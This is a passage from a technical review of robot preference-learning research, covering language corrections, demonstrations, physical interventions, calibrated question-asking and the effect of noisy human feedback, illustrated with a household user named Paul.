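The FLEX researchers tested all three edits in small grid worlds. In one, a robot has to cross a kitchen while avoiding a stove and a kettle, and a fridge is irrelevant. The correction is always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The researchers varied the robot's starting features to create seven scenarios that need different edits. For example, a robot that starts out tracking the stove and the fridge has to drop the fridge and broaden "stove" to "heat source".

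FLEX was compared with ALGAE and two other methods. In Mask-From-Exhaustive (MFE), the language model lists every feature it can and then removes the irrelevant ones. In the "unscaffolded" method, the language model writes a complete new list in one go. The scores use the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | Unscaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
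| GENERALIZE | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| MASK | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| ADD and GENERALIZE | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ADD and MASK | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| GENERALIZE and MASK | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX's lead over ALGAE and MFE is partly due to the choice of scenarios, most of which call for edits that those methods can't make. The unscaffolded method is a fairer comparison because it can make any edit, and it still did worse every time. But all four methods used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. A current model might do much better without the three separate steps.

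The researchers also tested each edit separately 105 times. ADD gave the wrong result in 8.6 percent of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7 percent and MASK in 3.8 percent. If these errors are independent, all three edits are correct 83 percent of the time (0.914 × 0.943 × 0.962), so about one correction in six would leave a mistake in the list.

### Five corrections in a row

People at home will correct a robot more than once, so the researchers also tested sequences of five corrections on a simulated Franka, a robot arm common in research. In the coffee version, the user first sees only a bowl and says, "Go near the bowl," wrongly thinking it matters. A laptop then appears, and the user tells the robot not to spill on it. In the third stage, the bowl overlaps with the laptop, so the two instructions conflict, and the user tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

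In the fourth stage, a phone overlaps with the laptop, so a robot that tracks only the laptop will avoid both. In the fifth stage, the laptop is gone, and the same robot ignores the phone. The user could not have caught this mistake by watching the robot in the fourth stage, because it behaved correctly there.

After each correction, the researchers tested the robot's current features on all five stages. FLEX reached a high score after one or two corrections and stayed there, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. FLEX must have broadened "laptop" to "electronics" before anyone mentioned a phone, because it did well on the last stage so early.

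That guess was right here because the researchers had defined the user's preference as protecting all electronics. But Paul may care about the laptop only because it holds his unfinished book. In that case, the robot would make detours around an old calculator, and he might never find out why.

### Twelve people with an assigned preference

The researchers then recruited 12 people from a university pool, five of them with little or no experience of robots. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and MFE, each method on a different task: carrying coffee past electronics, a lit candle past flammable objects, and a bowling ball past fragile ones. They typed five corrections per method, and the robot's behaviour changed after each one. After using each method, they rated it on five scales from 1 to 7.

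Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for how well it did the task (p = 0.035), how well it understood their intent (p = 0.006) and how well it avoided unintended changes (p = 0.047). Against MFE, only the difference in understanding intent was significant (p = 0.031). FLEX also had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could have been due to chance.

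The researchers chose each preference for the participants to teach and showed them a goal trajectory next to the robot's current one, so they only had to describe the difference between two animations. At home, Paul has no goal trajectory to look at, and he may know only that something about the robot's route bothers him.

Participants saw only simulations, because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real Franka arm, and FLEX learned the assigned preferences by the end of the sequence. This shows that FLEX can learn from corrections written in people's imprecise wording, but the study didn't test whether ordinary users could also supply the demonstrations.

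The choice of preferences is a bigger problem. Almost everyone wants coffee kept away from laptops and candles away from tissues, and a language model could guess this before the user says anything. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX relies on this kind of common sense, which fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Those are the preferences users most need to teach, since a manufacturer could build in common ones like "keep liquids away from electronics" at the factory.

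GENERALIZE broadens a feature by picking from a list of each object's properties, which suggests it could go wrong when the user's reason isn't on the list. In the researchers' example, the bowl's properties are wooden, lightweight, round and dishware. If Paul tells the robot to keep away from the bowl because it belonged to his grandmother, none of these properties captures his reason, so the language model should not broaden the feature. If it picks "dishware" instead, the robot will start to avoid the plates too.

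A fairer test would let people teach the robot their own preferences, including odd ones, and then check whether it behaves as they wanted in a new room.

### "A bit slower"

After watching a robot move, people often say things like "a bit slower" or "farther from the stove". *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning from such phrases. The method places trajectories and phrases in a shared space, where each trajectory is a point and each phrase is an arrow.

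To build the space, they train two neural networks on pairs of trajectories, A and B, each with a phrase that describes how B differs from A. If e(A) and e(B) are the two points and v is the arrow, the probability that the phrase fits is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−v · [e(B) − e(A)]))

Training moves the points and arrows until the arrow for "slower" runs from faster trajectories towards slower ones. At this stage the phrases describe only how trajectories differ, not which ones anyone prefers.

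The program can then turn one remark into several comparisons. Suppose the space has just two directions, speed and clearance, and Paul watches a route at (0.6, 0.1). He says "farther from the laptop", and the arrow for this phrase is (0, 1). The program adds the arrow to the route and gets an imaginary route at (0.6, 1.1), which it assumes Paul would prefer to the one he saw. In a weighted sum of speed and clearance, this means his weight for clearance is positive.

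Paul could also have said "faster", which would have given an imaginary route at (1.6, 0.1). Since he didn't, the program assumes that he also prefers (0.6, 1.1) to that route, and so that clearance matters more to him than speed. It would have learned much less from a single comparison of two routes.

The second assumption can mislead. Paul may care most about speed but not mention it because the route is already fast. A reward function that is a plain weighted sum would get this wrong, but Hirota and colleagues use a neural network, which can in principle learn that extra speed matters less once the robot is fast enough. In their simulations, using both kinds of inferred comparison worked better than using either alone.

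They also compared the method with ordinary comparisons on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, which had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Ten people gave 20 rounds of each kind of feedback, and half of them started with comparisons. Every five rounds, the participants rated the trajectory the program currently ranked best. Those ratings were significantly higher with language over the whole session (p < 0.05), and average scores in a survey afterwards were 23.9 percent higher.

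Each round also took 11.3 percent less time with language, even though participants had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten were satisfied with the time efficiency of language, and only one with that of comparisons. But clicking on the better option is less work than describing what is wrong, and eight participants found comparisons convenient, while only six found language convenient.

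These results may make language feedback look somewhat better than it is. The same ten people had already practised giving language feedback in an earlier experiment, which Hirota and colleagues mention as a possible source of bias. The program also picked the pairs for comparison at random instead of by information gain. A third study, with another ten people, used information gain to choose the trajectories for language feedback, but the improvement in ratings was not statistically significant.

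Preparing the shared space for the toy kitchen also took 321 trajectories and 496 sentences, and the robot can respond only to remarks about objects that appeared in this training. Each phrase can cover only one feature. The method has no reliable way to interpret remarks that aren't comparisons, such as "be careful around that stove", even though people talk this way.

### How gentle is "gently"?

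The method of Hirota and colleagues captures the direction of a change better than its size. Training pushes every arrow towards the same length, so "a bit slower" and "much slower" have about the same effect. For some chores, the user's preference is mostly about degree. Paul may want the robot to wipe his old table firmly enough to remove a coffee ring but gently enough to spare the varnish.

One approach is to add words like "gently" to the written instructions for a vision-language-action model. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) argue that this requires training examples labeled with many degrees of gentleness, which are expensive to collect. Their method needs labels only for the two extremes.

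A neural network assigns each demonstration a single number, z, for its style. Training makes the gap between two numbers proportional to the difference between the two movements:

|z₁ − z₂| ≈ β × d(ξ₁, ξ₂)

Here d is the average distance between the two movements at matching moments, and β is a constant. Equal steps in z therefore produce roughly equal changes in behaviour. A language model receives the range of z, its current value and a label for each end, such as "gentle" and "firm". When the user asks for a change, the model picks a new value of z, and the robot's policy acts on it.

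If z runs from 0 (gentle) to 1 (firm) and is now 0.3, "a bit more firmly" moves it to between 0.4 and 0.5, because the researchers told the language model to treat "slightly more" as 10 to 20 percent of the range and "much more" as 30 to 40 percent. Paul may mean a different amount by "a bit", but he can repeat the request.

Robledo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm wiping a table and a real arm folding a T-shirt with a person. TacStyle came closest to the target style in both tasks. Models that took the language directly did about as well when every style in the training data was labeled, but did worst when only the extreme styles were. For folding, the researchers also repeated the request "a bit more loosely than before" five times. TacStyle's folds got steadily looser, while the other models soon kept producing the same fold.

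A second language model, rather than users, wrote the requests, and people are likely to be less consistent. A single number also can't represent "firmly but slowly", which combines two preferences. Robledo and colleagues expect that adding dimensions would require a way to keep the preferences separate.

### Vague requests

Sometimes a request doesn't specify the task. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) studies requests such as "help me with the laundry", where the robot has to work out which job the user means before it matters how to do it.

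PARAssist observes which tasks people do themselves and which they hand to the robot. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and lifting. A simple statistical model learns which demands distinguish the tasks people hand over from those they keep. When the user makes a vague request, the vision-language model proposes up to ten ways to help and scores each one's relevance to the situation. PARAssist multiplies each score by the estimated probability that the user would want help with such a task, and offers the best suggestions as questions.

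The researchers ran three versions of the laundry request ten times each. In each version, the user had previously asked for help with only one kind of task: reaching high, bending or heavy lifting. At least one of the top two suggestions fitted both the user's pattern and the laundry task in 9 of the runs for reaching and all 10 for both bending and lifting. Without the personal part of the score, neither suggestion fitted the pattern in 7 of the runs for reaching and 6 of those for lifting.

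The patterns were much cleaner than those in real life, where someone who carries a heavy basket because the robot is charging would look like someone who prefers to carry it. PARAssist also took about a minute on average to make its suggestions. A faster setting took a little over 20 seconds but gave worse results in two of the three versions. Most people could have said what they wanted in that time. A second test used a real robot at a university reception desk, but members of the research group played all the parts. Aliasghari and Nejat list user studies as future work.

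A demonstration can also clear up a vague sentence. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says only "stay away" while guiding the robot's arm around a laptop. A language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same start and end points and infers what the user was avoiding. The program then learns a reward function that ignores everything else in the scene. When instructions were clear, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier one that also combined demonstrations with language.

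In a simulation with six simple preferences, the language model interpreted vague instructions correctly 76.4 percent of the time. The robot would therefore have learned the wrong preference from almost one vague instruction in four, when it could have asked the person to clarify.

### When should a robot ask?

Asking questions helps a robot avoid mistakes, but constant questions are tiresome. Language models are bad at deciding when to ask because they are often confident in wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule called KnowNo that corrects for this overconfidence.

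The user or manufacturer first sets a target, such as choosing correctly 85 percent of the time. The researchers collect a few hundred example instructions with known right answers and record the score the language model gives each right answer. They then set a threshold that about 85 percent of these scores reach. In use, the robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

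Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and Paul says, "Put my cup on the table." The language model gives the low table 0.55, the dining table 0.35 and the desk 0.10. Two options are above the threshold, so the robot asks which table he means. If the low table had scored 0.85, the robot would have put the cup there without asking. The rule still works when the language model is overconfident, because the model's wrong answers in the examples lower the threshold, and the robot then asks more often.

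Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the robot knew. With a target success rate of 75 percent, it completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. But it needed help in 92 percent of the trials. When a preference is personal and the user hasn't mentioned it, the robot may have to ask.

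The rule assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever they choose. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the second assumption. The robot generates several possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and adds the option "none of the above". If only one movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks the person to choose. If only "none of the above" passes, a question wouldn't help, so the robot asks a person to take over and demonstrate.

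Yuan and colleagues tested a robot with the instruction to put a block in "my dominant-hand side hole". If all the robot's candidate movements lead to the right-hand hole, a language model tends to give that hole high confidence, even though the user may be left-handed. The researchers therefore have the model list the possible meanings first and then score the movements under each one. With this change and the option to ask the user, success on ambiguous instructions was 15 percent higher than with an earlier method without calibration. Simply telling the model to reason step by step made it ask far too often, in some tests almost every time.

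As with comparisons, a good question is informative and easy to answer. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) applies this to requests for one of several similar objects. If Paul asks a robot for his mug, "The red one?" is a better question than one about the mug's exact height, even if both would narrow the choice equally.

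A single success target also treats all mistakes alike, so a cup on the wrong coaster counts the same as a cup of coffee in the laptop. It would make more sense for the robot to ask whenever

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose a question causes Paul 1 unit of annoyance, the wrong coaster causes 2 and a ruined laptop causes 1,000. If the robot is 95 percent sure in both cases, the expected annoyance from acting without asking is 0.1 for the coaster and 50 for the laptop. It should put the cup down without asking in the first case and ask in the second.

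Someone has to set these penalties, as with the penalty for each comparison. KnowNo also needs examples that resemble the situations the robot will face, because its threshold holds only for situations like them. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect the examples in the user's home, with the user telling it what they meant each time. In their experiments, labelling 400 examples took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

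## What can a robot learn from being shown a task or being interrupted?

Paul could give the demonstrations FLEX needs himself. Or he could teach the robot during a chore, without a separate lesson, by grabbing its arm when it does something he dislikes.

### Copying a demonstration or inferring the reason for it

A robot can learn from a demonstration in two ways. *Imitation learning* trains the policy to predict the person's action from what the robot senses. Nobody has to list features, and the robot picks up the person's style along with the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain the person's actions.

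The best-known weakness of imitation is that errors compound. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a robot loading a dishwasher. A small error puts it in a situation that no demonstration covered, so its next movement is worse, and eventually it may break the dishes.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually uses the same rule as FLEX, P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(w · Φ(ξ)). A real room allows countless possible trajectories, so programs can only approximate these probabilities.

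One demonstration can fit different preferences. Suppose Paul takes hold of the robot's arm and moves a full cup slowly across the table. He may be afraid of spilling it, or he may not want to wake Ines, who is asleep on the sofa. Say a brisk carry takes 10 seconds and a slow one takes 20. Whatever his reason, Paul puts a weight of −0.1 on each second. He also puts a weight of −4 on sloshing if he fears a spill, or on noise if he wants quiet.

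| Carry | Time | Sloshing | Noise | Score if he fears spills | Score if he wants quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup, brisk | 10 | 1 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Full cup, slow | 20 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Empty cup, brisk | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Empty cup, slow | 20 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Paul would carry a full cup slowly 95 percent of the time under either preference, so that demonstration doesn't change how likely each one is, and neither would ten more like it. But if he moves an empty cup briskly, the probability that he was worried about spills rises from 50 to 94 percent.

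Imitation doesn't solve this problem, because a robot that has only copied someone carrying full cups will probably carry the empty one slowly too. That is right if Ines is asleep, but it wastes time if she isn't.

### Three ways to demonstrate

Remote control gives the cleanest data, because it records the robot's own camera images and the commands that moved its joints. But the operator must learn to control an unfamiliar body through a headset or a pair of controllers. Korkmaz and Bıyık needed 120 demonstrations, collected with a virtual-reality headset, to train a robot arm to a mediocre standard at fitting a block through a hole.

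Companies therefore pay people to demonstrate tasks. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. The experts at 1X and the operators at Tau do related work. In each case, the robot learns the operator's way of doing the task, not the customer's.

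Guiding the arm by hand takes much less practice. At Yale, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. In the tutorial, participants moved the arm around, watched one successful run and one failed run that the experimenter corrected, and handled two similar runs themselves. They then supervised 64 runs alone.

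The arm has to be built to give way when somebody pushes it, and the person has to stand beside it. Participants in the study had to be able to stand for up to an hour, which would exclude some of those who most need help at home. More precise corrections were also associated with more physical effort.

The most natural way to demonstrate is to do the chore oneself while the robot watches. The difficulty is that a human hand and a robot's gripper move differently, so the robot can't copy the movement directly. Bıyık describes a method called HAND that gets around this by searching the robot's memory:

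1. The user performs the task once in front of a camera, such as a phone's.
2. The program traces the path of the user's hand through the video.
3. It searches a library of old robot recordings for scenes with similar objects, and then for stretches in which the gripper followed a similar path.
4. It briefly retrains the policy on those stretches, giving the closest matches the most weight.

For example, a robot that watches a user lay a tablecloth might find old recordings of bed-making. According to Bıyık, user demonstrations like this are about five times faster to collect than remote-controlled ones, and a real robot arm learned long tasks from a single demonstration in under four minutes.

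HAND is limited as a way to teach preferences because the robot imitates its own past behavior, so it can adopt only a manner that is already in the library. The search also matches paths even when their speeds differ. If Paul pours slowly on purpose, the robot may learn the path of his hand but not the slow pace.

### Practising from a description

A robot can also learn a new task without a demonstration of it, if it gets feedback on how well it is doing from another source. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to provide this feedback. The network takes a video of the robot and the instruction as input, and estimates how much of the task is done.

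1. People demonstrate 15 to 20 tasks in the place where the robot will work, about five times each. The researchers add some 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data.
2. The network learns to score progress. Halfway through a successful video, the right answer is 0.5. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the right answer is 0 throughout. A language model also rewords each instruction from the robot's own workplace, so that the network copes with different phrasings.
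3. The program makes artificial failures by running videos backwards. In an example of Bıyık's, it cuts a six-frame video of a robot grasping a cup after the fourth frame and rewinds it by two. The result looks like a robot that reaches the cup and then drops it, and the correct scores are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6.
4. The network scores the original demonstrations, and reinforcement learning on this stored data produces a first policy.
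5. The user describes a new task. The robot tries it, the network scores each moment of the attempt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.

Without rewound videos, the network would be trained only on successes and might reward a robot for fumbling. Zhang and colleagues tested the network by having it rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at tasks it had not been trained on. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true order when training included rewound videos, and 0.56 when it did not.

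In simulation, the robot had a 79 percent success rate on eight new tasks, about twice that of the best rival scoring method. This is an average over the middle half of the results, and the researchers had picked tasks on which the first policy already behaved reasonably. On a real pair of arms, an hour of practice raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12 to 68 percent. But the robot had already seen demonstrations of two of them, separating cups and folding a towel. The other three were opening a bin amid clutter, putting a cup on a plate and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box.

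Somebody also has to stay with the robot while it practises, to put everything back after each attempt and signal when it succeeds. Practice didn't help a policy that started out confidently doing the wrong task.

The robot learns from all this how to complete a task. The network scores progress, so a cup carried over the laptop and one carried around it could both finish with a score near 1. A user could include how to do the task in the description, as in "pour slowly", but the experiments measured only whether the robot completed the task.

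### What a push can teach

The robot will eventually do something Paul wants to stop. Researchers call it an *intervention* when a person stops a robot or takes over while it is acting. One simple way to teach the robot from interventions is to give it a fixed penalty, such as −1, for each one.

Bıyık objects that recording a correction only as −1 discards how the person corrected the robot and what they were trying to achieve. If Paul pushes the cup sideways on Monday because it is over his laptop, and down on Tuesday because it is too high, the robot records −1 both times, so it learns that something was wrong but not what to do instead.

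Robots used to learn even less from a push. They gave way for safety and then returned to their original path, so the person had to keep pushing until the task was over. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating the push as information about the reward function. Their program bends the rest of the planned path in the direction of the push and assumes that the person would prefer the result. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the bent path:

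new w = old w + α × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the robot starts with Ines's weights, −1 per second and 0.5 per 10 centimetres of clearance. It plans a route that takes 10 seconds and passes 10 centimetres from the laptop. Paul's push changes the route to one that takes 12 seconds and passes 40 centimetres away. With α = 0.1, the weight for time becomes −1 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.8, and the weight for clearance becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8.

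A second push of the same size changes the weights to −0.6 and 1.1. The 18-second detour around the laptop now scores −4.2 and the direct route −4.9, so the robot switches to the detour. The real program updates its weights continually during a push and replans immediately, so Paul benefits on the same trip.

The robot has also lowered its estimate of how much Paul minds waiting. The new estimate may be right, or his push may have lengthened the route by accident. In a follow-up paper, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out that people often correct robots imprecisely, and they add a way to reduce such unintended learning.

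Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original method with ten people and a JACO arm that carried a cup. Participants had to get the arm to hold the cup upright, keep it close to the table or keep it away from a laptop. The learning arm required less force and time from them than an arm that returned to its old path, and it came closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for each). Participants rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other arm, but didn't find it any more predictable.

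These corrections did teach the robot how to carry the cup, since it would have delivered the cup without them. But the researchers chose the preferences and showed participants the desired path beforehand. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the robot was set up in advance to treat only its speed and one other feature as relevant.

### What timing and silence can teach

The moment at which Paul steps in is informative too. Korkmaz and Bıyık point out that a person is more likely to stop a robot that is heading for a glass jar on the edge of a counter than one heading for a plastic jar. They also note that people have to act on a guess about what the robot will do next. Their method, MILE, puts both ideas into a formula, which for a person with one particular action in mind is

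P(intervene) = F(value of the person's own action − value of what they expect from the robot − c)

F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50 percent and 2 becomes 98 percent. The constant c is the effort it takes to intervene.

Suppose Paul is standing next to the robot, so c = 1. He takes over with probability F(3 − 1) = 98 percent to save a glass jar worth 3 points to him, and with probability F(0.5 − 1) = 31 percent to save a plastic jar worth half a point. A fixed penalty would count the two rescues equally.

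The same formula lets the robot learn when Paul does nothing. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to two cases. In one, Paul finds its behaviour fine and would gain nothing by taking over. In the other, he finds it bad and would gain 3 points. If he is beside the robot and leaves it alone, the probability that he finds its behaviour fine rises to 97 percent. If he leaves it alone while on the sofa, where having to get up makes c = 4, the probability rises only to 54 percent. A robot that assumed the same c everywhere would mistake Paul's reluctance to get up for approval.

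In the block-fitting task, a person supervised the arm for three runs at a time and took over with a game controller when necessary. After four rounds, or 12 runs, the arm succeeded 80 percent of the time, while other methods that learn from interventions made little progress. These runs were in addition to the 120 demonstrations. The arm learned a skill rather than a user's preference, since the block fits through only one hole.

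Korkmaz and Bıyık also had ten people supervise the robot. Their formula was better than a neural network trained on earlier interventions at predicting when these people would step in. The formula assumes that the person has an accurate idea of what the robot will do, and it accounts only for the current moment, although people often wait to see whether a robot will recover.

The Yale study of 60 people gives a stronger reason for caution about silence. Wang and colleagues set the arm to succeed without help in either 25 or 75 percent of runs. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the worse robot (p < 0.0001) and to correct the better one when it didn't need it (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss some of its mistakes. Participants had a reason to intervene, because they had been told that the robot was learning from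 them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

If people behave this way at home, a robot that treats silence as approval will make its worst mistake when it is performing badly, because it will misread its owner's resignation as approval. A program could allow for this by interpreting silence in light of the robot's recent record, but MILE's formula doesn't.

Timing seems most useful early in a correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested a program that guessed where a person wanted the robot to go. Adding the correction's timing improved the guess when the program was given only where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first moved it, but helped little when the program was given where they let go.

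The newest work, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026), turns each correction into many small comparisons, including comparisons between moments in the seconds before the person steps in. The method assumes that, in the person's view, the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so each moment before the intervention was better than the next. It also assumes that the person's path was better than the rest of the robot's plan.

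In a test on 876 corrections from the Yale experiments, comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about a second. Comparisons from after the intervention were particularly good for inferring where the person wanted the object. A version that used both did well on each task, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data. The paper reports 120 participants, but the study it cites for the data reports 60. Nobody has yet used these learned values to control a robot, so it is unknown whether they would reduce how often people have to correct it.

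### Corrections at a robotics company

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has used corrections on a much larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a VLA that the company first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then improved on the job. The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong.

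A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, with a heavy penalty if the attempt will fail. The program uses it to judge each stretch of behaviour:

advantage = predicted steps before − steps taken − predicted steps after

If the network predicted 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts only 30, the advantage is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, so the robot did better than predicted. The program labels each action "positive" or "negative" depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold, and trains the VLA on all of the data with these labels. When the robot is later put to use, its instructions include the "positive" label. This way, it can learn from its bad attempts without imitating them.

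Every action an expert took during a correction counts as positive. The researchers call this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. It would be riskier with ordinary users, because the participants at Yale often corrected a good robot for no reason.

The training more than doubled how many espressos and varied laundry items the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved its failures. The robot succeeded in over 90 percent of attempts at every task except the varied laundry. The company also had it make espresso for 13 hours straight and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

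It's hard to say how much of this came from the corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot learned only from its own attempts, and its hourly output still rose by 50 percent over two rounds of training. For assembling boxes, each round combined 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, and output doubled after two rounds. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes. They write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or use them to improve subtle aspects of behaviour such as overall speed.

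Many household preferences are about subtle aspects of this kind, such as speed. The reward in these experiments already favors speed, because the robot loses a point for each step. If Paul wants the robot to handle his cups slowly, he is asking for the opposite of what it was trained to do.

One experiment came closer to teaching a preference. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and the researchers began to count an attempt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot met this standard 97 percent of the time, with no corrections or new demonstrations. The researchers call this relatively little data, but at up to 200 seconds per attempt, it could take up to 67 hours to collect, and somebody has to judge each attempt.

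## How well do ordinary people teach, and how much will they do?

The collar experiment required judging 1,200 folded T-shirts, which is work for an employee. People at home will give a robot far fewer judgments, and some will be wrong. How much harm these errors do depends on which questions people get wrong as well as how often.

### Five ways to answer badly

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The students, who knew only the goal, answered 100 comparisons. Nearly 40 percent of their answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for the task, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

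If such errors were equally likely on every question, each answer would give at most 0.03 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits from someone who errs 10 percent of the time. The 100 answers would total at most about three bits, which seems too few to specify a backflip. But the robot learned to do several in a row, so the students were probably right about most of the questions that mattered. Some of their "errors" may also have been differences in taste, since nobody asked whether they wanted the same backflip as the experts.

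Testing with real people is slow, so researchers mostly use simulated teachers. These are programs that answer according to a known reward function, with some flaw added on purpose. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defined five such flaws, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses them.

| Kind | What the simulated teacher does | How Paul might do it |
|---|---|---|
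| Stochastic | Errs at random, more often when the scores are close | Two routes look about equally good, and he picks the worse one |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip | He forgets that the cup passed over the laptop at the start |
| Mistake | Reverses a fixed share of its answers, such as 10 percent | He presses the wrong button |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips are poor | Both routes spill the coffee, so he moves on |
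| Equal | Calls two clips equal when their scores are close | He doesn't mind either way |

The myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step left in the clip. In a 25-step clip, the first step therefore counts 8 percent as much as the last (0.9²⁴).

A stochastic teacher is a noisily rational one, so the usual learning programs already account for its errors. The mistake teacher is harder to learn from because, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, it gets easy questions wrong as often as hard ones, and no reward function can explain those answers.

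The skip and equal teachers withhold information but never give a false answer. In Lee and colleagues' tests, they did little harm, while wrong answers often led to poor results. On a difficult task, getting a simulated four-legged robot to walk, learning from the skip and equal teachers even worked better than learning from a teacher who always picked the better clip.

### What wrong answers cost

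*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the B-Pref results as showing that PEBBLE performs 20 percent worse when 10 percent of the answers are wrong. The paper's own experiments suggest that the loss varies a lot by task. They compared PEBBLE's way of learning a reward with a new method, HSBC, on three simulated tasks. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of its score with no wrong answers.

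| Task | PEBBLE-style, 10% wrong | PEBBLE-style, 30% wrong | HSBC, 10% wrong | HSBC, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 71 | 30 | 99 | 81 |
| Walking | 95 | 62 | 96 | 91 |
| Standing up | 80 | 65 | 110 | 79 |

These are averages of only five runs, and the 110 is probably luck.

HSBC starts with a wide range of candidate reward functions and removes those that contradict too many of the teacher's answers. If one contradiction were enough, a single mistake by the teacher would permanently remove the right candidate. The program therefore takes answers in batches of ten and allows for some errors in each batch. If it allows for up to two, a candidate must agree with at least eight answers to be kept.

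Someone has to choose that limit without knowing how often the user errs. In the main experiments, the limit matched the true error rate. But a person who errs at random 10 percent of the time will get two or more answers wrong in about a quarter of all batches of ten, so a limit of one in ten would often be too strict. Guessing high seems safer. In a test with 20 percent wrong answers, performance changed little when the assumed error rate was 30 percent but dropped sharply when it was zero. However, a looser limit removes fewer candidates per batch, so the user would probably have to answer more questions.

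RIME, a method from Cheng and colleagues, tries to find wrong answers by calculating how likely each answer was under the reward function learned so far. It ignores answers that look too unlikely and reverses any that had less than one chance in a thousand.

This helps, but it takes a lot of answers. When 30 percent of the answers were wrong, a simulated arm trained on 10,000 of them succeeded at pressing a button 39 percent of the time, and one trained on 20,000 succeeded 80 percent of the time. With PEBBLE, the success rate after 20,000 answers was 22 percent. Even at four seconds each, 20,000 answers would take 22 hours.

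RIME could also mistake an unusual preference for an error. Suppose Paul wants a wide detour around the laptop except when the cup is empty. His first answers about empty cups will contradict what he has taught so far, and RIME may ignore or reverse them.

The main tests of both methods spread the errors evenly over the questions. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the errors depend on what the clips showed. They tested RIME on a simulated running task where 40 percent of the answers were wrong. It scored 309 when the errors were evenly spread, but almost zero when they fell on pairs of clips that looked alike and for which the learned reward function's prediction was uncertain. Across all the kinds of error they tried on this task, one of three methods with no filter for wrong answers usually did better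 than RIME.

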